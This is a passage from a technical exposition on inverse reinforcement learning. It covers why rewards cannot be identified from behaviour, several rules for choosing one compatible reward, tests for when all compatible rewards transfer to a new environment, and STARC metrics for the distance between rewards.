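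The theorem allows every conceivable planner. Restricting the planner to a plausible family excludes the backwards expert and the expert who wants nothing, but it does not always identify the reward. The family of softmax experts with an unknown $q$ contains only reasonable people, yet it still leaves the reward anywhere above 2.77. Reddy and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann to explain why learning rewards and beliefs together did poorly in their simulation. The known tasks that Reddy and colleagues use tell the observer what the person wants on some occasions, which is the kind of information missing in the theorem's setting. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019), who also learned the model of behaviour and the reward in two separate steps, concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties.

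Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey shows that economists still mostly fix one of the two unknowns. They usually fix the beliefs, by assuming that these are correct, and occasionally the reward, as in the study of tennis servers. Either way, they cannot confirm the fixed quantity from the data unless they also observe people in other conditions.

An observer can mistake other things besides beliefs for preferences. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, warn that a flexible reward can absorb the effects of errors in the location data, unavailable options, how travellers entered the sample, and congestion. For instance, if a bridge was closed while the observer collected the data, a model that treats it as open will infer that drivers dislike it and predict that they will avoid it after it reopens.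 Congestion is harder to handle because the drivers cause it themselves. A toll that diverts some drivers changes travel times for the rest, so the dynamics each driver faces depend on the other drivers' preferences.

Tran and colleagues recommend stating which actions were possible, how the data were recorded and how travellers affect one another, and using machine learning for the rest. They find strong evidence that learned models can reproduce travel on existing networks, but limited evidence from real interventions or from transfer to other networks.

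## Choosing one reward from the compatible set and using it in a new environment

Even after using every available restriction and environment, an observer will often be left with many compatible rewards, and may have to act anyway. Suppose the bakery has moved to Park Street and a robot must walk home on the woman's behalf. As before, let $x$ be how much more she likes Mill Street itself than Park Street, and let $y$ be the discounted pleasure of reaching the bakery. Her walks before the move showed that $x+y=1$, so Mill Street is now worth $x-y=1-2y$ more to her than Park Street. The robot should take Mill Street if $y<0.5$ and Park Street if $y>0.5$, but her earlier walks give no information about $y$.

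Any rule that picks one reward, or one policy, therefore adds an assumption of its own.

### Maximum margin

Ng and Russell's linear program picks the reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives most clearly. For rewards that depend only on the state, it maximizes

$$\sum_s\min_{a\ne a_1}\Big[(T_{a_1}-T_a)(I-\gamma T_{a_1})^{-1}R\Big](s)-c\sum_s|R(s)|\qquad\text{with } |R(s)|\le R_{\max},$$

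subject to the inequalities that make the expert's action $a_1$ optimal. The square bracket is the amount by which the expert's next state is better, on average, than the next state after action $a$. The second term, with a weight $c$ that the observer chooses, penalizes large rewards. Without the limit $R_{\max}$, one could increase the margin forever by multiplying the reward.

In the earlier example with three states, the expert goes to A from everywhere and stays there. With $R_{\max}=1$ and no penalty, the program assigns a reward of 1 to A and −1 to both B and C. With $c=2$, it assigns 1 to A and 0 to the other two. B and C get equal rewards in both cases, although the expert never had to choose between them. If A became unavailable, the observer would predict that the expert is indifferent between B and C, based only on the rule used to choose the reward.

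Margin maximization narrows the choice of reward even less when the reward can also depend on the action. The margin is then the gap $g(s,a)$ between the expert's action and the others, which doesn't depend on the free value function $v$, so only the limit on the size of the reward restricts $v$. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call margin maximization a heuristic whose justification comes mainly from imitation.

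### Maximum entropy

Maximum causal entropy resolves only part of the ambiguity. If the reward is 0 everywhere, every policy is optimal for a perfect expert, whereas an entropy-regularized expert has exactly one optimal policy $\pi_r$ for each reward $r$. This rules out the zero reward for any expert who does not choose actions uniformly at random. But identifying the reward requires exactly one reward for each policy, and by Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, every value function $v$ still gives a reward compatible with the expert's policy.

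In practice a program that uses this model still returns a single reward. A common procedure maximizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log\pi_r(a_n\mid s_n)-\Omega(r),$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty, for example on large or complicated rewards. All compatible rewards give the recorded actions the same probability, so among them the program picks the one with the smallest penalty. Without a penalty, the result depends on where the optimizer started, as it did in Cao and colleagues' experiment with six random starting points.

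Lazzati and Metelli call these methods "best-case" because the resulting policy is guaranteed to be right in a new environment only if the method picks the true reward. They cite several experimental studies in which such methods failed to generalize.

### Bayesian priors

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, returns a probability for every reward instead of a single reward. The observer starts with a prior $P(r)$ and updates it with the recorded actions:

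$$P(r\mid\text{data})\ \propto\ P(r)\prod_t\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Two compatible rewards give any record of behaviour the same likelihood, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities always equals the ratio of their priors. An observer who starts out thinking the woman is twice as likely to be a bread lover as a tree lover will still think so after watching her for ten thousand evenings. More data can rule out rewards that don't fit her behaviour, but can't change the relative probabilities of those that do.

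A natural way to express ignorance is to make every reward between −1 and 1 equally likely for each state and action. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior can favour some policies over others before the observer has seen anything. In the two-state example with $\gamma=0.5$ and perfect experts, if the four rewards are drawn independently from this prior, staying put in both states is optimal 14% of the time, while each of the other three policies (always go to A, always go to B, always switch) is optimal 29% of the time. Staying in both states is optimal less often because, when staying in A has a noticeably higher reward than staying in B, it is worth leaving B to get to A.

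Whether this is a fault depends on what the observer knows. Someone who believes that rewards are spread evenly should accept the uneven distribution over policies that follows. Lazzati and Metelli assume an observer without this belief, and conclude that the prior adds information the observer does not have.

### The average of the compatible set

Suppose the observer of the walk home is willing to say that $y$ lies between 0 and 0.8, with all values equally likely. The robot could then minimize its average loss. For a policy $\pi'$ and reward $r$ in the new environment, the loss is

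$$L(\pi',r)=\max_\pi V^\pi(r)-V^{\pi'}(r),$$

where $V^\pi(r)$ is the expected discounted total of $r$ under $\pi$, without an entropy bonus. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi'$, and the second is linear in $r$. Averaging $L$ over the compatible rewards therefore gives a constant minus $V^{\pi'}(\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Lazzati and Metelli conclude that the observer only needs to compute $\bar r$ and plan with it, even if the new environment also has constraints such as a fuel budget.

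For the robot, the average of $y$ is 0.4, which makes Mill Street worth 0.2 more than Park Street, so the robot always takes Mill Street. The compatible set is unbounded in general, so the average exists only after the set is limited, and the choice of limits affects the average. Lazzati and Metelli limit the value function and the gaps instead of the rewards. In the simplest version, they require $|v(s)|\le C_1$ and gaps of at most $C_2$, and treat all combinations within these bounds as equally likely. With suitable bounds, every policy they consider gets equal weight in the environment where the expert acted.

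This choice makes the average easy to compute. The bounds on $v$ are symmetric around zero, so $v$ averages to zero and both terms that contain it vanish from the recipe for compatible rewards. What remains, up to a positive scale and an added constant, is:

| Model of the expert | Average reward for action $a$ in state $s$ |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for any other |
| Entropy-regularized | $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ |
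| Boltzmann-rational | $\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\max_b\pi(b\mid s)$ |

The second row is the short-sighted reward that sets $v=0$. It depends only on what the expert did, not on the transition probabilities or discount factor of the expert's environment, so knowing the dynamics makes no difference to the reward this rule selects. An agent that plans with this reward in a new environment looks for chances to repeat the expert's actions in the states where the expert took them.

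Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same thing. On a 10 × 10 grid, a perfect expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. In the new environment, each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction. The policy from the average reward resembled one that reproduces the expert's visits to each state-action pair as closely as the new environment allows. The main difference was that the average reward gave all visited cells equal weight, however long the expert had spent in them. Lazzati and Metelli did not compare the result with a true reward, so the simulations illustrate the rule but do not test whether it predicts an expert's behaviour.

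An observer can estimate the average reward from recorded behaviour alone. If the expert is perfect, the observer needs to see each state the expert visits only once. If there are 20 states, the expert visits all of them, and the least visited one appears in 10% of runs, Lazzati and Metelli's bound guarantees the exact average reward with 95% probability after 60 runs of at least 20 steps. For an entropy-regularized expert with four actions, each with a probability of at least 5%, their bound for estimating every reward to within 0.1 is about 25 million runs. Rare actions take more data because the estimate uses the logarithm of each action's probability. Bounds like this usually overstate the data needed.

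They present the rule as the best available when the observer has no further information, but observers usually have some. For example, someone watching a commuter knows that arriving at work matters more than standing at a bus stop, and a rule that averages every state's value to zero ignores this. Lazzati and Metelli report that Fu, Luo and Levine had already considered the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and found that it could fail in new environments, which led them to assume a reward that depends only on the state.

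### The least-squares reward

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the smallest compatible reward, measured by its average square over the expert's own behaviour. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the long-run share of time that the expert spends on each state-action pair. The rule picks the $v$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\Big(\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big)^2,$$

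and the expression in brackets is then the reward. Exactly one $v$ achieves the minimum. Because even a constant reward has a positive square, the rule also fixes the added constant, by making the expert's long-run average reward zero.

In the two-state example, the expert spends four sevenths of its time staying in A and one seventh on each of the other three choices. The rule gives $v(A)=1.18$ and $v(B)=0.94$, with rewards of 0.37 for staying in A, −0.90 for moving from A, −0.22 for staying in B and −0.34 for moving from B. If someone locks the door out of A, this reward predicts that the expert chooses "stay" there 78% of the time, but the correct figure is 60% if the far-sighted reward from the earlier example is the true one.

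Belomestny and colleagues describe their reward as a canonical representative of the compatible set and say that it does not remove the ambiguity. Their error rates accordingly measure the distance from the least-squares reward, not from the expert's true reward. They estimate the policy by penalized maximum likelihood, take logarithms and then solve the least-squares problem. With high probability, the average squared error is at most of order

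$$\lambda^2\Big(\log\frac1\alpha+2\Big)\Big[\Delta+\frac{C_N\,\tau}{N}\Big],$$

where $N$ is the length of the record and $\alpha$ is the smallest probability that any candidate policy gives to an action. The term $\Delta$ measures how badly the best candidate policy fits the expert, $\tau$ is roughly the number of steps before the expert's position no longer depends on where it started, and $C_N$ grows only logarithmically with $N$. The least-squares step therefore doesn't magnify errors in the policy.

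When states are points in a $d$-dimensional space and the expert's action values $Q$ vary smoothly, the squared error shrinks like $N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\beta$ measures the smoothness. With $\beta=2$, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions and about 11 times as much in ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove that no method can beat this rate even if the observer knows the shaping function in advance, so the limit on the rate comes from estimating the policy. They also give a version for unknown transition probabilities. It approximates the expected next value with a limited set of basis functions, which adds further error terms.

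With enough data, the observer of the two-state expert would arrive at 78% very precisely. The expert's behavior would match this prediction if its true reward were the smallest one, but there is no general reason why it should be. If someone works for a single large payoff at the end of a long task, the square of their reward is large at that point, and the rule will usually replace that reward with one that spreads the payoff over the earlier steps.

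### Planning for the worst case

Instead of averaging over the set, the robot can guard against its least favourable member. Lazzati and Metelli proposed this rule in an earlier paper of 2025. It chooses the policy that solves

$$\min_{\pi'}\ \max_{r}\ L(\pi',r),$$

where $r$ ranges over the compatible rewards whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. In the walk home, with $y$ between 0 and 0.8, the loss from taking Park Street is at most 1 (if $y=0$) and the loss from taking Mill Street is at most 0.6 (if $y=0.8$). If the robot takes Mill Street with probability $p$, its expected loss is at most the larger of $1-p$ and $0.6p$. The two are equal at $p=0.625$. The table compares this with the other ways of choosing, with losses per evening.

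| How the robot chooses | Takes Mill Street | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the compatible reward with $y=0.8$ | never | 0.31 | 1 |
| Plans with the average reward | always | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| Plans for the worst case | 62.5% of evenings | 0.19 | 0.375 |

The worst case depends on the limits the observer sets on the reward. If the observer knew that $y$ was at most 0.5, taking Mill Street would never lose anything, and the rule would always choose it. Without limits, every policy would have an infinite worst loss. Lazzati and Metelli also object that the limits of −1 and 1 introduce an unknown bias, that the resulting policies may be too cautious, and that the problem is computationally hard in general.

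### When every compatible reward gives the same policy

Sometimes the choice makes no difference. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test of this for entropy-regularized experts. Suppose the observer has seen two experts with the same reward $r(s,a)$ in environments 1 and 2, and wants to predict behaviour in environment 3, whose transition probabilities and discount factor are known. Write the matrix $M$ from their identification test as $(B_1\ \ {-B_2})$, where $B_i$ stacks the blocks $I-\gamma_iT^i_a$ for all the actions $a$, and build $B_3$ in the same way for environment 3. Theorem 11 states that every reward compatible with the first two experts gives the right policy in environment 3 if and only if

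$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}B_1&-B_2&0\\B_1&0&-B_3\end{pmatrix}=\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}B_1&-B_2\end{pmatrix}+|S|.$$

This follows from counting dimensions. The reward changes that leave both experts' behaviour unchanged correspond to solutions of $B_1w_1=B_2w_2$, which form a space of dimension $2|S|$ minus the rank of the smaller matrix. Likewise, the changes that would leave all three experts' behaviour unchanged form a space of dimension $3|S|$ minus the rank of the larger matrix. If the larger matrix's rank is higher by exactly $|S|$, the two dimensions are equal. Observing a third expert would then not narrow down the reward, so all the remaining rewards already predict the same behaviour in environment 3.

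The same count works for a single observed expert. Every reward compatible with its behaviour transfers to environment 2 exactly when $(B_1\ \ {-B_2})$ has rank $|S|$, which is 2 in the two-state example. Locking the door out of A gives a rank of 3, so transfer fails, as the varying predictions for "stay" showed. If instead the door stays open, every move now fails half the time, and the expert's discount factor rises from 0.5 to 2/3, the rank is 2. Every compatible reward then predicts that the expert will still stay in A 80% of the time and in B 50% of the time, because the higher discount factor exactly offsets the effect of the failed moves.

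Rolland and colleagues also give a simple condition for transfer across discount factors. If some action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking the two actions in either order leads to the same place, then observing two experts who differ only in their discount factors is enough to predict a third with any discount factor. A robot on a chequered board whose edges wrap around meets this condition, because going up and then right leads to the same cell as going right and then up. The two experts' behaviour does not reveal whether the robot prefers white cells to black ones, but that preference would not affect its behaviour at any discount factor. On Rolland and colleagues' ordinary grid, the moves do not quite commute at the edges, but the prediction still worked, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. They also give an example with two actions that do not commute, in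 which transfer fails.

Rolland and colleagues give an example of transfer without identification in Windy Gridworld, a 400-state grid with four wind directions. The equation in Theorem 11, extended to more experts, held for four experts who each faced a different distribution of winds, although the reward was still ambiguous. They then took a reward that reproduced the four experts' behaviour but differed from the true one, and trained a policy on it under a wind distribution that none of the experts had faced. The resulting policy was optimal for the true reward.

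Four experts were probably enough because any wind distribution over four directions is a weighted sum of four independent ones (some weights may be negative). The wind distribution affects an expert's plans only through the average value of the next state over the four directions, so a change to the reward that stays hidden under four independent distributions should stay hidden under all of them. This supports Rolland and colleagues' conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions.

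The investment model gave the same result with only two firms, whose productivity volatilities were 0.02 and 0.04. The reward was not identified there either, but the test showed that every compatible reward would give the right policy for a firm with a volatility of 0.6.

Changing the wind or the volatility doesn't change the effects of the expert's own actions, which probably explains why transfer succeeded in both experiments. Locking a door, however, changes what an action does. The observer can run the test before choosing a reward, and needs a selection rule only if the test fails. An observer who can still choose which environments to watch can use Villin and colleagues' active method to look for the most helpful demonstrations.

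### How far apart two rewards are

When the test fails, the observer may still want to know how much the ambiguity matters, which the numerical difference between rewards doesn't measure. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly but ranks all policies the same way. The rewards $0.001r$ and $-0.001r$ have almost the same values but rank policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate instead compare rewards by the behaviour they favour, using the STARC metrics mentioned earlier. One computes such a metric in three steps. First, replace each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping or next-state redistribution. One way is to pick any fixed policy $\pi$, compute its value function $V^\pi$ under the reward, and take

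$$c(r)(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

The next step is to divide each standard version by its size, so that scale no longer matters, and the last is to measure the distance between the two results. Skalse and Abate's preferred metric uses the smallest of the equivalent rewards as the standard version. This is much like the least-squares reward, but with the same weight on every transition. The metric then halves the Euclidean distance so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

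They prove that this distance bounds the harm from using the wrong reward. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the expected totals under two rewards. If $r_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\ \le\ U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(r_1,r_2)$$

for some constant $U$ that doesn't depend on the rewards. They call a distance with this property sound. STARC metrics are also complete, meaning that for every pair of rewards there are two policies for which the loss is at least a fixed fraction of the distance. Any other distance with both properties agrees with the STARC metrics up to constant factors.

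The distance depends on the dynamics. The table compares the short-sighted reward with each of four rewards that are compatible with the two-state expert, before and after someone locks the door out of A.

| $v(A)-v(B)$ | Predicted "stay" in A, door locked | Distance, door open | Distance, door locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (short-sighted) | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (far-sighted) | 60% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2.77 | 50% | 0 | 0.74 |
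| 10 | 3% | 0 | 0.99 |

All four rewards rank every policy in the same order when the door is open, but the last one ranks them almost in reverse when the door is locked.

### Transfer from one environment

The largest distance between two compatible rewards, the diameter of the compatible set, measures how much the behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward. Skalse and Abate show that for entropy-regularized and Boltzmann-rational experts, the diameter is 0 in the environment where the observer watched the expert. For a perfect expert, it is usually positive even in that environment. In the three-state example with a state-only reward, a compatible reward that gives A and B the same value and C a much lower one is 0.87 away from the one with B and C swapped. The diameter for a perfect expert is 0 only in special cases, such as when the expert shows that every action is optimal in every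 state, because all policies are then equally good.

Skalse and Abate's results on transfer are much more negative, and hold under the same conditions as the theorems on wrong dynamics and discount factors. If the discount factor changes, or the transition probabilities change for even one action in one state, the diameter of the compatible set in the new environment is 1, the largest possible value, whatever the expert's policy.

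These theorems don't contradict the Windy Gridworld result, because they make different assumptions. Skalse and Abate consider a single environment and let the reward depend on the next state, while Rolland and colleagues use several environments and rewards of the form $r(s,a)$. Skalse and Abate point out that their theorems on changed transition probabilities don't apply to rewards of that form, because two such rewards never differ by redistribution alone. Theorem 11 then shows which changes of environment are safe.

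Restricting the reward to $r(s,a)$ does not guarantee transfer, as the locked door shows. With the door locked, the two-state expert's compatible set still has diameter 1, because $v(A)-v(B)$ is unbounded in both directions. Limits on the value function reduce the diameter. If the observer knew that A and B differed in value by at most 2, the diameter would be 0.29, and the predicted probability of "stay" would lie between 60% and 92%. Skalse and Abate suggest a similar approach for limits that are only probable. If the true reward very likely belongs to a smaller set, such as rewards that are zero almost everywhere, and the learning method returns a reward from that set, then any guarantee that holds within the set holds for the inferred reward with the same high probability.
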